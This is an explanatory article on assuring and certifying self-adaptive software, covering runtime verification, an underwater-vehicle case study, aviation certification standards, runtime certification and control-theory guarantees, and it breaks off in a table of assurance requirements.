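# Assurance and verification of software that reconfigures itself at runtime

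## What self-adaptive software is and what it means to assure it

Self-adaptive software changes its own parameters or structure while it runs, in response to changes in itself or its surroundings. A drone may abandon its mission and land when its battery runs low. An online service may switch suppliers when its current one slows down. Ordinary software relies on a human operator to notice and handle such problems. *State of the Art on Self-adaptive Systems* (2025) describes self-adaptive software as pursuing goals supplied by the operator through changing conditions, with little or no human help.

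*Using Models at Runtime to Address Assurance for Self-Adaptive Systems* (Cheng, Eder and colleagues, 2014) traces runtime assurance in control engineering back to devices like the centrifugal governor, which sensed the speed of a steam-driven machine and adjusted the flow of steam to keep it steady. A governor moves only one valve, whereas self-adaptive software can swap whole components and change the connections between them. This makes the software harder for an engineer to vouch for, because a month after launch it may be running in a configuration that nobody tested.

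### The managed system and the adaptation logic

Researchers divide a self-adaptive system into two parts. The managed system does the useful work. The adaptation logic, also called the controller, the managing system or the autonomic manager, observes the managed system, decides on changes and carries them out. In an example from *Bridging Safety and Security in Complex Systems* (2026), the managed system is a drone, and the adaptation logic plans its missions and adjusts its behaviour to complete them. *Engineering Trustworthy Self-Adaptive Software with Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Calinescu, Weyns and colleagues, 2017) describes a currency-trading system built from six services, including market analysis and order placement. Its adaptation logic chooses which outside supplier performs each service.

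A configuration is one setting of everything the adaptation logic can adjust, and the adaptation space is the set of configurations the logic can choose from. The trading system has two suppliers for each of its six services, so its adaptation space has 2⁶ = 64 configurations.

Cheng and colleagues describe the managed system as being, at any one moment, an ordinary program suited to one set of conditions. The adaptation logic turns it into a different ordinary program suited to another set. On this view, each program must meet the requirements, and the adaptation logic must choose properly among them. The changeover must be checked separately, because a switch at the wrong moment can lose data or cut off a transaction halfway.

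The adaptation logic usually runs as a loop of four steps, which Kephart and Chess proposed as part of IBM's autonomic computing initiative. It monitors the managed system and its environment, analyses the data to determine whether the system needs to change, plans the actions needed to change it, and executes them. The steps share a store of knowledge, which typically includes models of the managed system, so the loop is usually abbreviated to MAPE-K. For the drone, monitoring supplies the battery level, analysis shows that it is too low, planning produces a sequence of actions that ends in a safe landing, and execution sends the commands. Calinescu and colleagues consider this by far the most common loop in self-adaptive software, though some designs start from control theory instead.

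### Verification, testing, assurance and certification

Verification checks whether a system, or a model of it, satisfies a stated property. A mathematical proof covers every case, but is feasible only for a small part of a system or a highly abstract model of it. Runtime verification checks the real system while it operates. It takes much less work because it examines only a trace, the sequence of events or states that an observer records in one run.

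Testing puts the system into chosen situations and compares what it does with what it should do. Weyns, Bencomo and colleagues point out in *Perpetual Assurances for Self-Adaptive Systems* (2019) that testing covers only a finite number of situations, so it cannot guarantee that a self-adaptive system fully complies with its requirements. They add that tests before deployment cannot deal with unanticipated conditions, and those are the conditions that engineers make software self-adaptive to handle.

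Assurance is broader than verification and testing, which both contribute to it. The current international vocabulary standard, ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2025), defines it as "grounds for justified confidence that a claim has been or will be achieved". Test results, inspections, simulations and audits can all supply such grounds.

Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems*, define certification as an independent body's determination that a system complies with the regulations, and they stress that the assessment is legal rather than scientific. Cheng and colleagues list certification among the tasks of assurance, but it is useful to separate the two, because engineers produce the evidence while a regulator decides whether it is enough, and may have no rule for deciding. Most of the standards that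 Fisher and colleagues surveyed offered little or no guidance on autonomy and uncertainty, so the developer of a self-adaptive system could have good evidence and still have no settled way to get it accepted.

Weyns and colleagues' working definition of assurance for self-adaptive software is "providing evidence for requirements compliance", which engineers can do offline and complement online. Offline evidence comes from work not directly connected to the running system, such as a proof completed before launch. Online evidence comes from activities connected to the running system or under its control. The definition is unusual in including online evidence, because this allows the software to compute some of the evidence for its own fitness while it runs.

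Weyns and colleagues go further, arguing that supplementing offline evidence with online evidence is not enough. They propose "perpetual assurances", a process in which people and the system jointly produce new evidence from the system's conception to the end of its operation. The standards do not yet cover this. ISO/IEC/IEEE expressly leave out the vocabulary for assuring a service under ongoing operation and management, which is close to the situation of self-adaptive software. However, their definition of a claim is compatible with perpetual assurances, because a claim applies for some duration and under stated conditions, and its evidence need only cover that duration and those conditions.

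### Model checking, temporal logic, Markov chains and assurance cases

Model checking automatically checks whether a formal model satisfies a property by exploring every state the model can reach. In practice, this works only for abstract models or fairly simple components, and the result applies to the real system only as far as the model resembles it.

Temporal logic is a formal language for statements about order in time, with terms such as "always" and "eventually". Engineers use it to state properties precisely enough for a model checker to check. For example, Calinescu and colleagues require of all the adaptation logic they build that whenever the analysis begins, it eventually ends.

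A Markov chain models a system as a set of states with probabilities of moving between them, where those probabilities depend only on the current state. A sensor taking a reading might move to the state "accurate" with probability 0.9 and to "inaccurate" with probability 0.1, whatever its earlier readings were. Probabilistic model checking uses such a model to compute the probability of a specified behaviour or the resources it uses, such as the sensor's average energy use per minute.

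An assurance case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is fit for a stated use in a stated environment. It breaks a large claim into smaller ones until each can be supported by a piece of evidence. Calinescu and colleagues give the example of a heating system's software. The claim that the software is always safe rests on claims that its control function is safe (supported by simulation), that its monitoring function is safe (supported by testing), and that the two functions are independent (supported by formal proof).

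### The underwater vehicle

Calinescu and colleagues apply all of this to a simulated unmanned underwater vehicle that gathers data about the ocean. Such vehicles are well suited to self-adaptation because operators cannot stay in contact with them during a mission to retune them when something goes wrong. Gerasimou, Calinescu and colleagues (2017) later packaged the simulated vehicle as *UNDERSEA*, a shared simulator on which other researchers can try out their own adaptation logic.

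The vehicle carries three sensors that all measure the same thing, say salinity or temperature. They differ in speed and in appetite for power:

| Sensor | Normal rate (readings per second) | Energy per reading | Energy to switch on | Energy to switch off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 3 J | 10 J | 2 J |
| 2 | 4 | 2.4 J | 8 J | 1.5 J |
| 3 | 4 | 2.1 J | 5 J | 1 J |

Some readings are not good enough for the mission, and the share of good ones falls as the vehicle speeds up. In the simulator, the probability that sensor *i* gives an accurate reading at speed *sp* is 1 − α*ᵢ* · *sp*, where α*ᵢ* varies by sensor and lies between 0 and 0.15.

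The adaptation logic can switch each sensor on or off and can set the speed. (A lower-level control system inside the vehicle then holds that speed; it belongs to the managed system.) Three sensors with at least one of them on give 7 combinations. Calinescu and colleagues consider 21 speeds between 1 and 5 metres per second for each combination, so the adaptation logic has 7 × 21 = 147 configurations to choose from. It must choose so as to meet four requirements:

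- **R1, throughput.** The vehicle takes at least 20 sufficiently accurate measurements for every 10 metres it travels.
- **R2, energy.** The sensors use no more than 120 joules per 10 metres.
- **R3, cost.** If several configurations satisfy R1 and R2, the vehicle uses one with the lowest cost, where cost = *w*₁*E* + *w*₂/*sp*. Here *E* is the sensors' energy use over 10 metres, and the positive weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ express how much the operator cares about saving the battery and about finishing quickly.
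- **R4, safety.** If the adaptation logic has not found a configuration that meets R1 to R3 within 2 seconds of a change in a sensor's rate, it reduces the speed to zero.

Some rough arithmetic, ignoring the energy used in switching, shows how these requirements interact. With only sensor 1 running, at its normal 5 readings per second, a vehicle moving at 1 metre per second covers 10 metres in 10 seconds. It takes 50 readings and uses 150 joules, which breaks R2. At 5 metres per second it takes only 10 readings in 2 seconds, which breaks R1 even if all of them are accurate. At 2 metres per second it takes 25 readings and uses 75 joules, which meets both requirements if at least four in five readings are accurate. For a given set of sensors, R2 therefore sets a minimum speed and R1 a maximum. Both terms of the cost fall as speed rises, so the qualifying speed with the lowest cost is the fastest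 one that R1 permits.

Suppose the sensor slows to 3 readings per second, as it does for a while in a sample mission that Gerasimou and colleagues provide. At 2 metres per second, the vehicle then takes only 15 readings per 10 metres, so a previously acceptable configuration breaks R1 even though the speed and choice of sensors haven't changed.

Calinescu and colleagues put R1, R2 and R3 among the requirements that nobody can verify before launch, because all three depend on the rates at which the sensors actually deliver readings, and these can be measured only at sea. R3 also requires comparing configurations. To show that one is the lowest-cost configuration that qualifies, the adaptation logic must calculate how the alternatives would perform at the current rates.

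R4, by contrast, depends only on the adaptation logic, which must order a stop if it does not find a suitable configuration in time, whatever the sensors are doing. Calinescu and colleagues established R4 before launch by model checking. The property they checked, written in temporal logic, is that whenever the analysis has run for more than 2 seconds, a plan eventually follows in which the new speed is zero. Zero speed is the vehicle's fail-safe configuration, a setting that engineers verify in advance and that the system adopts when it has found no other that meets the requirements. A stationary vehicle makes no progress on its mission, but it also does not travel without adequate measurements. It waits until the adaptation logic finds a suitable configuration, perhaps because a sensor has recovered, or until a human operator sends new instructions.

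The formula for R4 guarantees that a stop will eventually follow, but not how soon after the 2 seconds. Calinescu and colleagues also assume that the vehicle works correctly and that the four requirements are the right ones. If the motor fails to respond to the command to stop, the vehicle keeps moving even though the proof about the adaptation logic still holds. Evidence about the motor has to come from conventional engineering, which their method does not cover.

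For R1 to R3, engineers can do part of the work in advance. Calinescu and colleagues write a Markov model of each sensor before launch, leaving the reading rate as an unknown parameter. At sea, the monitor step supplies the rate, and the analyse step uses probabilistic model checking to compute each configuration's expected number of accurate readings and expected energy use. Until the loop has run once, there is no such evidence for any configuration in which the vehicle moves, so they start it at zero speed with all its sensors off.

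## Separating what can be verified before deployment from what cannot

Engineers could prove one of the underwater vehicle's four requirements before launch and had to leave the other three until the vehicle was at sea. Whether a requirement can be proved before launch depends on what its proof assumes. The requirements engineers Zave and Jackson worked out a way to write down these assumptions in 1997, and *Self-Adaptive Software Needs Quantitative Verification at Runtime* (Calinescu, Ghezzi and colleagues, 2012) uses it to define self-adaptive software.

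### Specification, assumptions and requirements

The requirements, R, describe what people want to happen in the world. The specification, S, describes what the software must do where it meets the world, such as which data it reads and which commands it sends. The domain assumptions, D, describe how the world behaves by itself. Engineers aim to show that S and D together entail R (S, D ⊨ R), meaning that R is true whenever S and D are both true. S is seldom enough alone. For example, software that sends an alarm signal gets help to a patient only if the alarm service passes the signal on.

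Calinescu and colleagues illustrate the relation with a medical-assistance system that relies on three outside services. One analyses a patient's data, one changes the patient's drugs and one raises an alarm. S describes the order in which the software calls them, and D gives each service's failure rate and cost. Among the requirements is a limit of 0.005 on the probability that a call to the analysis service is followed by a failed alarm. For that to happen, the analysis must succeed, its result must call for an alarm, and the alarm service must then fail. In the example, the analysis service fails with probability 0.0015, a result calls for an alarm with probability 0.12, and the alarm service fails with probability 0.04. The probability of the unwanted sequence is therefore

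(1 − 0.0015) × 0.12 × 0.04 ≈ 0.0048

The system narrowly meets the requirement. If the alarm service's failure rate rises from 4% to 4.2%, the result is about 0.00503 and the system violates the requirement, even though nobody has changed the software.

After the failure rate rises, the derivation is still mathematically valid, but one of its premises is now false, so its conclusion no longer applies to the running system. Calinescu and colleagues list three ways that software can turn out to violate the relation after release: the program does not satisfy S, the environment diverges from D, or R does not capture what the users want. With ordinary software, developers deal with all three offline by changing, retesting and redeploying the software.

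Calinescu and colleagues use "self-adaptive" for software that handles changes in D by itself. In the medical example, the monitor step detects that the alarm service is failing more often, which replaces D with new assumptions, D′. The analyse step finds that S and D′ no longer entail R. The plan step then selects another supplier for the alarm, which gives a new specification, S′, and checks that S′, D′ ⊨ R. The software can sometimes do this before any harm occurs. For example, the requirement covers only alarms that follow an analysis, so an alarm that fails after a patient presses the button does not itself count against it. But the failure raises the estimated failure rate, which the software can use to predict that the requirement is at risk of being violated.

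When the software repairs one premise, however, it changes another. A proof about S does not carry over to S′, because the new alarm supplier has its own failure rate and price. Engineers can avoid this problem by writing S broadly enough to cover the adaptation logic and every configuration it might choose. They did this for the underwater vehicle's stopping rule, so that proof holds whichever configuration the vehicle is in.

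Measurement cannot reveal a change in R, however. Suppose the hospital lowers its limit from 0.005 to 0.003. The services behave as before and the probability is still 0.0048, but the system now fails a requirement it met the day before. Somebody has to give the software the new limit, and every piece of evidence that relied on the old one needs review.

The example also shows that the verification depends heavily on which parts of D the engineers treat as unknown. Calinescu and colleagues let the failure rates and costs vary but fix the share of results that call for an alarm at 0.12. That share presumably depends on the patients. If the system takes on sicker patients and the share rises to 0.13, the probability rises to about 0.0052. The system then violates the requirement, even though no quantity the monitor watches has changed.

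### Sources of uncertainty

Weyns and colleagues classify 15 sources of uncertainty in self-adaptive software into four groups. The last column of this table, which relates each group to S, D and R, is not part of their classification.

| Group | Sources | Example | Mainly affects |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | Simplifying assumptions; model drift; missing parts; future parameter values; adaptation functions; automatic learning; decentralisation | The software swaps a component, but its model still describes the old one | S, and the models of it |
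| Goals | Eliciting requirements; specifying goals; future changes of goal | A new regulation tightens a limit | R |
| Context | Execution context; sensor noise; differing sources of information | A sensor gives slightly different readings of an unchanged temperature | D |
| People | Human in the loop; multiple ownership | A supplier alters its service without telling the company that relies on it | D |

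They also ask whether each uncertainty comes from a lack of accurate information (epistemic uncertainty) or from inherent variability in the thing described (aleatory uncertainty). This matters for planning evidence because measurement can remove epistemic uncertainty but can only quantify aleatory uncertainty. The underwater vehicle faces both. It can measure a sensor's reading rate at sea, but monitoring cannot establish beforehand whether the next reading will be accurate, because that is a matter of chance.

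Few real sources of uncertainty come purely from lack of knowledge or purely from inherent variability. Weyns and colleagues attribute five of the 15, including model drift and simplifying assumptions, to lack of knowledge alone, and the other ten to a mixture of the two. A supplier's unannounced change is an example of a mixture, because the supplier knows what it has done but the customer may be unable to tell the change from chance.

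A separate scale in the same taxonomy runs from complete knowledge, through awareness and then unawareness of an uncertainty, to total ignorance. This scale may be the most important one for deciding what to leave until runtime. Engineers can leave a parameter open in the model for the monitor to fill in only if they know it will vary, as they might with a sensor's rate.

Weyns and colleagues divide the evidence by when engineers can obtain it. Engineers can use traditional offline methods for the parts of the system and environment that uncertainty barely affects. For the rest, they have to wait until observation has reduced or quantified the uncertainty enough. Some parts may not exist yet, as when software discovers a service and connects to it during operation. Engineers then have to determine which parts of the assurance to postpone until the missing part is available.

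Verification at runtime can focus on fewer states than verification before deployment. Cheng and colleagues point out that an analysis done during development has to cover every state the system could reach. At runtime, many of the unknowns have definite values. For example, engineers can only estimate network delay in advance, but a running system can measure it. The analysis can then concentrate on the current state and perhaps a few neighbouring ones, including states that engineers could not analyse during development because there were too many combinations to explore. The drawback is that engineers may learn of a problem only when people are already relying on the system.

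The two kinds of evidence can also support a single requirement together. Weyns and colleagues suggest that engineers use model checking before deployment to establish a safe envelope, a set of possible behaviours that all meet the requirement. At runtime, the system then needs to check only that its next change of state keeps it inside the envelope, which takes much less work than proving the change safe from scratch.

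### Verifying a finite adaptation space in advance

The vehicle has only 147 configurations, which a computer could check in an instant. Why don't engineers verify them all before launch and have the adaptation logic pick from the approved list?

*Closing the Certification Gaps in Adaptive Flight Control Software* (Jacklin, 2008) describes gain scheduling, which was then the most common form of adaptation in flight control. A gain is a number that sets how strongly a controller responds to an error. Engineers design an ordinary controller, then calculate and store a set of gains for each of a finite number of flight conditions and aircraft configurations. In flight, the computer selects the set that matches current conditions, such as airspeed and altitude. Within each condition the controller is a conventional one, so engineers can verify each set of gains by simulation and flight tests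 at its intended condition.

Jacklin, of NASA's Ames Research Center, calls gain scheduling a partial form of adaptive control and reserves "truly adaptive" for controllers that learn or estimate their parameters in flight. Gain scheduling changes the software's parameters during operation, so it fits the usual definition of self-adaptive software. However, assuring it is similar to assuring ordinary software, with some extra evidence that the computer selects the right set of parameters and switches smoothly. This works as long as designers can list the relevant conditions in advance and the aircraft can detect which one it is in.

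For the vehicle, engineers have to check every configuration under every condition. If they vary each sensor's rate in steps of 0.1 readings per second, from zero up to its normal rate, there are 51 × 41 × 41 = 85,731 combinations of rates, and about 12.6 million cases across the 147 configurations. A computer that checks a million cases per second finishes in 13 seconds. The engineers would also need an argument covering rates between the steps, which is not hard here because more readings can only help throughput and add to energy use. The objection is therefore strong for this small example. The vehicle would still have to measure its sensors' rates to know which table entry applied, but engineers could calculate all the entries on shore.

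The table stops being practical when more quantities can vary. If each sensor's accuracy and energy per reading can also drift, the six additional unknowns, with 41 values each, raise the number of cases to about 6 × 10¹⁶, which would take the same computer roughly 1,900 years. A more efficient method than brute force would help, but this growth is typical. Jacklin describes the same problem in simulation, where engineers try every combination of a few test values for each parameter. With five values each, three parameters require 125 runs and ten require almost 10 million. Engineers can space the values more widely, but this leaves large regions unexplored, which Jacklin considers unacceptable for certification.

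NASA's Langley Research Center built RASCLE to use simulation runs more efficiently. The tool finds the direction of parameter change that reduces an aircraft's stability fastest, then looks for unstable regions in that direction. This is a good way to find weaknesses, but a search that finds none does not prove that none exist.

Some adaptation spaces are infinite, and these interest NASA most. In *Development of Advanced Verification and Validation Procedures and Tools*, Jacklin, Schumann and colleagues describe learning controllers meant to recover a vehicle in difficulty and to maintain its performance when the operating environment is unknown, changing or poorly defined. A wing can lose any fraction of its surface, and an aircraft can be thrown into any attitude. Jacklin argues that no finite schedule of gains can cover all these cases, so designers fix the controller's structure and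 let it find suitable parameter values in flight.

Wilkinson, Lynch and colleagues (2016), in *Verification of Adaptive Systems*, note that limiting the range of such parameters does not make the number of possible values finite, because any interval contains infinitely many real numbers. They add that testers need to know the correct output to judge a test, but that output depends on what the controller has learned so far, which testers cannot directly observe. They suggest grouping parameter values into a few classes and verifying each class as a whole, but say that suitable techniques for doing this are not yet known.

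Engineers can verify an infinite number of cases in advance if one mathematical proof covers them all. Control engineers commonly use Lyapunov's method, in which they look for a quantity, computed from the aircraft's state, that is positive whenever the aircraft is away from its undisturbed condition and that never increases. The usual analogy is a marble that loses energy as it rolls around a bowl. If engineers find such a quantity, they know that the aircraft will settle down after a disturbance, whatever its exact size.

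Jacklin accepts the mathematics but doubts that it will be enough for certification. The proof depends on a mathematical description of how the aircraft responds, and damage changes that response. That description belongs to D in the relation above, so the proof no longer holds once the aircraft is damaged, which is when NASA wants to use the adaptive controller. The method also shows that the aircraft eventually settles but not how soon, and a controller that learns too slowly may be useless to a pilot who has seconds to recover.

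### Why certification expects a fixed version

Certifiers traditionally assess aircraft software as a finished product. In *Runtime Certification*, Rushby (2008) writes that they expect to examine the software, the system around it and all of the evidence in their final forms. This is sensible for conventional software, because a test result applies to the version tested. If the code later changes, engineers can rely on the result only with an argument that the change did not matter. In a report held by NASA on adaptive and intelligent algorithms for civil aviation, the companies Rockwell Collins and SIFT found the same assumption throughout the certification process, that engineers must completely specify and verify correct behaviour before the system operates.

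DO-178C is the main software standard in civil aviation. RTCA, a private association of aeronautical organisations, developed it to replace DO-178B, which dates from 1992. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) names the standard as its accepted route to approval. The FAA allows alternatives but has not defined any, so people generally treat DO-178B as a requirement, according to Jacklin. The standard calls for plans, requirements, test cases and version records, among other things. It applies to all airborne software and has no special rules for software that adapts.

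DO-178C is mostly about whether the program meets its requirements. Wilkinson and colleagues explain that the process assumes those requirements are correct and complete when they arrive from the aircraft's system designers. In the earlier notation, DO-178C produces evidence that the program satisfies S, and a separate safety assessment of the whole system considers whether S and D are enough for a safe flight. Self-adaptive software strains this division of labour because S was written for assumptions that are expected to change at runtime.

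Jacklin reviewed 25 kinds of material that DO-178B calls for and judged that 19 are no harder to provide for adaptive software than for any other. The six harder ones are performance requirements, software requirements, the verification plan, the test cases, the data collected over the software's life, and the overall plan for certification. The added difficulty is in stating what an adaptive controller should do and showing that it does it, not in producing source code or version records.

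Some developers of airborne software argue that existing methods can satisfy every guideline in DO-178B. Jacklin replies that anyone can write the required documents, but DO-178B provides no measure of whether their contents are good enough. The FAA and the engineering representative working with it on the application have to judge that. In 2008 they had no precedents, because the FAA had not certified any adaptive flight controller other than those based on gain scheduling. In 2016, Wilkinson and colleagues still described adaptive systems as unused in civil aviation.

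Wilkinson and colleagues, in a study that NASA's Langley Research Center and Honeywell carried out for the FAA, are more hopeful about DO-178C than about its predecessor. The study is research, not FAA policy. DO-178C's supplements on formal methods and model-based development let developers replace some testing with analysis, which can cover ranges of parameter values that testing cannot. Wilkinson and colleagues still don't think software assurance will be enough unless the system's designers first restrict the adaptation. They want requirements that state when adaptation may switch on, confine each learned parameter to a known and verifiable range, and specify what the system falls back to if a parameter leaves its range.

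Allowing a controller to adjust a gain only between two fixed limits makes it easier to verify, but the aircraft will sometimes need a value outside those limits and not get it. Jacklin makes the same point about narrowing the performance requirements, which means the controller does less but lets engineers write a much more specific plan for verifying it. He also raises the possibility of having the pilot switch the adaptation on, which might allow the FAA to treat it as a pilot's aid and certify it at a lower safety category. As a step in this direction, he cites an autopilot in Cirrus aircraft with a button that levels the wings from as much as 75 degrees of roll.

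In civil aviation, a proposed modification to an already approved aircraft or system triggers an impact analysis under the development guidelines ARP-4754A. Wilkinson and colleagues summarise the process: the analysis should include the effect on the original safety assessments, and the applicant then does the verification needed to show that the change has no adverse effects and confirms or updates the analysis. Regulations classify modifications as minor or major. This procedure depends on someone proposing a change before it is made. If a controller adjusts its own gains many times a minute, each adjustment cannot go through an impact analysis. The original approval would therefore have to cover the entire permitted range, and only a change to that range or to the method of adjustment would go through the procedure.

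Regulators have not yet decided how to apply their standards to AI. The FAA and its European counterpart, EASA, are developing guidance that emphasises model validation, transparency and continuous monitoring, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation*.

### Rushby's runtime certification

In *Runtime Certification*, Rushby proposes doing part of the certification while the system runs. *How Do We Certify for the Unexpected?* argues that if some of the adaptation moves to runtime, some of the assurance should move with it. Runtime certification would supplement the work done before deployment. Rushby thinks that work has become so effective that accidents seldom happen under the conditions designers anticipated, leaving those they did not anticipate, such as major structural damage, to be addressed.

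He begins by changing the basis of certification. Under a standard like DO-178B, the developer supplies prescribed evidence, and the argument that connects it to safety stays largely implicit. Rushby would have the developer write the argument out as an assurance case, and as far as possible as a theorem of the form

A₁, …, Aₙ, S ⊢ R

Here S is the system's design, R is the safety claim, and A₁ to Aₙ are the assumptions under which the design satisfies the claim. The symbol ⊢ means that R can be proved from the statements to its left. This is close to Zave and Jackson's relation, with D split into separate statements. Once engineers have listed the assumptions, they can ask what would make each one false and what would follow if it were. They can also generate monitors that check some of the assumptions in operation.

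Rushby expects violated assumptions to be the main source of failures in certified software. He gives the example of a Boeing 777 flying near Perth, Australia, on 1 August 2005. A unit that supplied the aircraft with air and motion data restarted while two of its accelerometers were faulty, but the restart procedure was designed on the assumption that at most one would be. The autopilot then reacted to essentially random data, and the aircraft made a series of wild movements.

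Rushby points out that the example also shows a limit of his proposal. A monitor could not simply have checked the assumption, because faulty components cannot always be detected. For such cases he suggests recording how the software behaves during its very thorough testing, and raising an alert when its behaviour in service departs from that record. An alert might mean that something is wrong, or only that a harmless situation has arisen that nobody tested. If the second is more likely, he recommends logging the event and leaving the system alone.

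A second group of monitors would check safety claims directly. Rushby would take these claims from the assurance case for the whole aircraft, because individual pieces of critical software usually meet their detailed requirements even when the aircraft is in trouble. In February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 lost power on the way to London because the tanks feeding them had run dry, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Both computers that managed the pumping had known faults. The system put the apparently healthier one in charge, and that computer gave the right commands but could not transmit them. Rushby traces the problem to faulty requirements, so checking the computers against their detailed requirements would not have caught it. A monitor that watched the fuel level in the tanks feeding the engines might have caught it.

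Runtime checks can also do harm. In May 1997, the display system of an American Airlines Airbus A300 registered a roll rate of more than 40 degrees per second, treated the figure as implausible and triggered a reset. The figure was correct, and the reset blanked the pilots' instruments while they were trying to recover from a serious upset. The check relied on an assumption about how fast an airliner can roll, and that assumption failed in an emergency, when the pilots most needed the display.

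Runtime certification therefore adds to what engineers must verify before deployment. Weyns and colleagues accept that if a system uses a model checker to produce evidence about itself for perpetual assurances, the model checker needs certification for that use. Wilkinson and colleagues, who cite Rushby, also require engineers to verify the runtime checks in advance. In their scheme for an adaptive flight controller, monitors check in flight for loss of stability, parameters outside their limits, broken assumptions and excessive use of computing resources. During development, engineers define and validate both the monitors and how the system recovers when one raises an alarm. They also have to show that switching the adaptive controller on or off does not jolt the aircraft, and that the controller does not drift away from a good solution by adapting to noise.

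The human part of certification is harder to move to runtime. Rushby calls certification ultimately a human judgement that perhaps should not become completely mechanical. A monitor can report a failed assumption within milliseconds, but no official can consider the report that quickly. The regulator would therefore have to decide before the first flight which reports count as evidence that the aircraft is still safe, and what the software may do when it receives any other report.

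## Setting assurance requirements from the Dagstuhl research roadmaps

A regulator that has to decide in advance which runtime evidence to accept needs criteria for judging it. Researchers on self-adaptive software worked on such criteria at three seminars at Schloss Dagstuhl, a computer science centre in Germany, in January 2008, October 2010 and December 2013. Each seminar led to a research roadmap, published in 2009, 2013 and 2017 respectively. Assurance is one of four topics in the first two roadmaps and the only topic of the last. The roadmaps are non-binding research agendas, but work from the last seminar includes ten requirements that a reviewer can use as a checklist.

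### Assurance in the 2009 and 2013 roadmaps

Cheng and her co-authors argue in the 2009 roadmap that traditional verification needs stable descriptions of the software and its requirements, which self-adaptive software does not provide. They describe operation as a series of modes. Flight control software has known modes, such as holding altitude and touching down, but damage to the airframe can create conditions that were unknown before deployment. Whenever the system or its surroundings change, the model must be updated and the properties that matter in the new situation checked again. Some properties, such as safety requirements, must hold in every mode, while others matter only in one.

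Full verification may be too slow for a system that changes quickly, so the roadmaps consider less demanding alternatives. One is proof-carrying code, in which a program comes with a formal proof that it obeys certain safety rules, and the host computer checks the proof before running it. Extending this to code that keeps changing was an unsolved problem. Where proof is not feasible, the roadmaps suggest showing that the adaptation converges, meaning that the system passes through temporary states and reaches a stable one at a predictable rate. They call that final state "desirable" rather than "correct" because engineers may not know the correct adaptation in an unforeseen situation. Convergence is weaker evidence than a proof, since a system can converge quickly on a bad configuration.

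They also discussed liability. If self-adaptive software enters a state nobody has tested, its vendor may struggle to show that it took the expected care. The vendor has a better defence if it can show that a safety mechanism could switch off the adaptation in a hazardous situation.

The 2013 roadmap by de Lemos et al. focuses on practical ways to verify software at runtime and to validate it, which means checking that it does what its users need. It describes the aim as the same as before deployment, but with much tighter limits on time and computing power.

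They used the idea of a viability zone, the set of states in which a system satisfies its requirements and desired properties. The underwater vehicle's zone moves when its sensors slow down. If only sensor 1 is on, all its readings are accurate and switching uses no energy, the zone covers speeds from 1.25 to 2.5 metres per second at the sensor's normal rate. At 3 readings per second, it covers speeds from 1 to 1.5 metres per second, where 1 is the lowest moving speed available.

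Adaptation can also change which quantities define the zone, for example by adding a component or requirement. The monitoring then has to change too, or the system will keep measuring the wrong ones.

Runtime checks can disturb a service. De Lemos and his co-authors suggested isolating tests by running them on a copy of a component, blocking the component while the tests run, or waiting until it is less busy. They also wanted checks to be incremental, so that a small change does not require rechecking everything.

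### Composing and decomposing assurance

*Software Engineering for Self-adaptive Systems* (De Lemos, Garlan and colleagues, 2017) organised the last roadmap around perpetual assurances, composing and decomposing assurances, and assurances from control theory.

Decomposition means breaking an assurance case into parts so that a change to the system requires new evidence only for the parts it affects. The case for any self-adaptive system must show that the adaptation logic monitors the managed system and its environment correctly, makes the right decisions and carries them out properly. It must also cover the development process, because engineers may change the managed system or the adaptation logic while the system is in service.

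Putting the parts back together is harder. Suppose one argument shows that a website responds quickly under heavy load, and another shows that it protects itself by taking suspect servers offline. Each may be sound on its own, but taking servers offline removes capacity that the performance argument relies on. De Lemos and colleagues note that two goals of one system can depend on each other in hidden ways like this even when they do not appear to conflict. Combining independently developed systems adds dependencies between their goals, resources and evidence.

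People normally judge whether an assurance case is convincing. Software that adapts without waiting for them needs a way to compute whether the case still holds and which claims need new evidence. De Lemos and colleagues leave this problem open. They suggest that a separate feedback loop might have to maintain the case, although its assumptions would also need checking at runtime.

### What control theory can guarantee

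Control theory offers guarantees about feedback loops in which a controller measures an output, compares it with a target and adjusts an input to reduce the difference. The loop is stable if its corrections bring the output towards the target over time. Overshoot is how far the output goes past the target before coming back, so a limit on it restricts the harm a correction can do. Settling time is how long the output takes to get within a chosen distance of the target and stay there, so a limit on it restricts how long the system can remain away from its target.

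Suppose an online service should respond in 200 milliseconds but currently takes 300. Its controller can rent extra computing power, and the designers believe each unit cuts the response time by 10 milliseconds. The controller adds 12 units for every 100 milliseconds above the target and removes units at the same rate when the response time is below it. The response time falls to 180 milliseconds, rises to 204 and then falls to about 199. The overshoot is 20 milliseconds, and the response time settles to within 5 milliseconds of the target in two steps.

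More generally, if each unit cuts the response time by *b* milliseconds and the controller adds *K* units per millisecond of error, an error *e* becomes

*e*′ = (1 − *bK*)*e*

after one step. The error shrinks if *bK* is between 0 and 2. In this example *K* is 0.12 and *b* is 10, so *bK* is 1.2 and the loop is stable. But if each unit really cuts the response time by 20 milliseconds, *bK* is 2.4. The response time then goes from 300 milliseconds to 60 and back up to 396, with each error larger than the last. The controller is the same, but it is now unstable because the model of the service was wrong.

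Control theory therefore needs mathematical models of the managed system, the controller and the loop they form. Engineers can allow for some error in these models. For example, the controller above is stable for any *b* below about 16.7. Engineers call a loop robust if it remains stable despite disturbances and uncertainty in its model, but they still have to justify the range of uncertainty they allow for.

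Such models are easiest to write when adaptation means adjusting a number, and less obvious for software that swaps whole components. De Lemos and colleagues acknowledge that no clear guidelines exist on how far control theory applies directly to self-adaptive software. Where a precise model is not feasible, they recommend using the theory's concepts to ask design questions, such as whether the available adjustments are powerful enough to move the system to its target. This may improve the design but gives no mathematical guarantee. They also leave open whether two controllers that are each stable remain stable when operating together.

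Even without a formal model, a claim about adaptation should include the conditions under which it holds. De Lemos and colleagues give the example of a system that adds web servers within two minutes of an overload and brings the load per server below a threshold within five. The claim might apply at all times, or only if demand stays constant after the initial increase, which is much easier to satisfy.

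### The ten requirements as a checklist

Weyns and colleagues set out ten requirements for perpetual assurances. They do not define what counts as failing a requirement, so the last column of this table is an interpretation.

| Group | Requirements | Signs of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Observing and quantifying uncertainty | 1. Keep observing the sources of uncertainty. 2. Quantify them and, where possible, reduce them. 3. Deal with several sources acting together. | The argument relies on a changeable quantity that nobody measures, an estimate with no margin of error, or checks that vary only one quantity at a time. |
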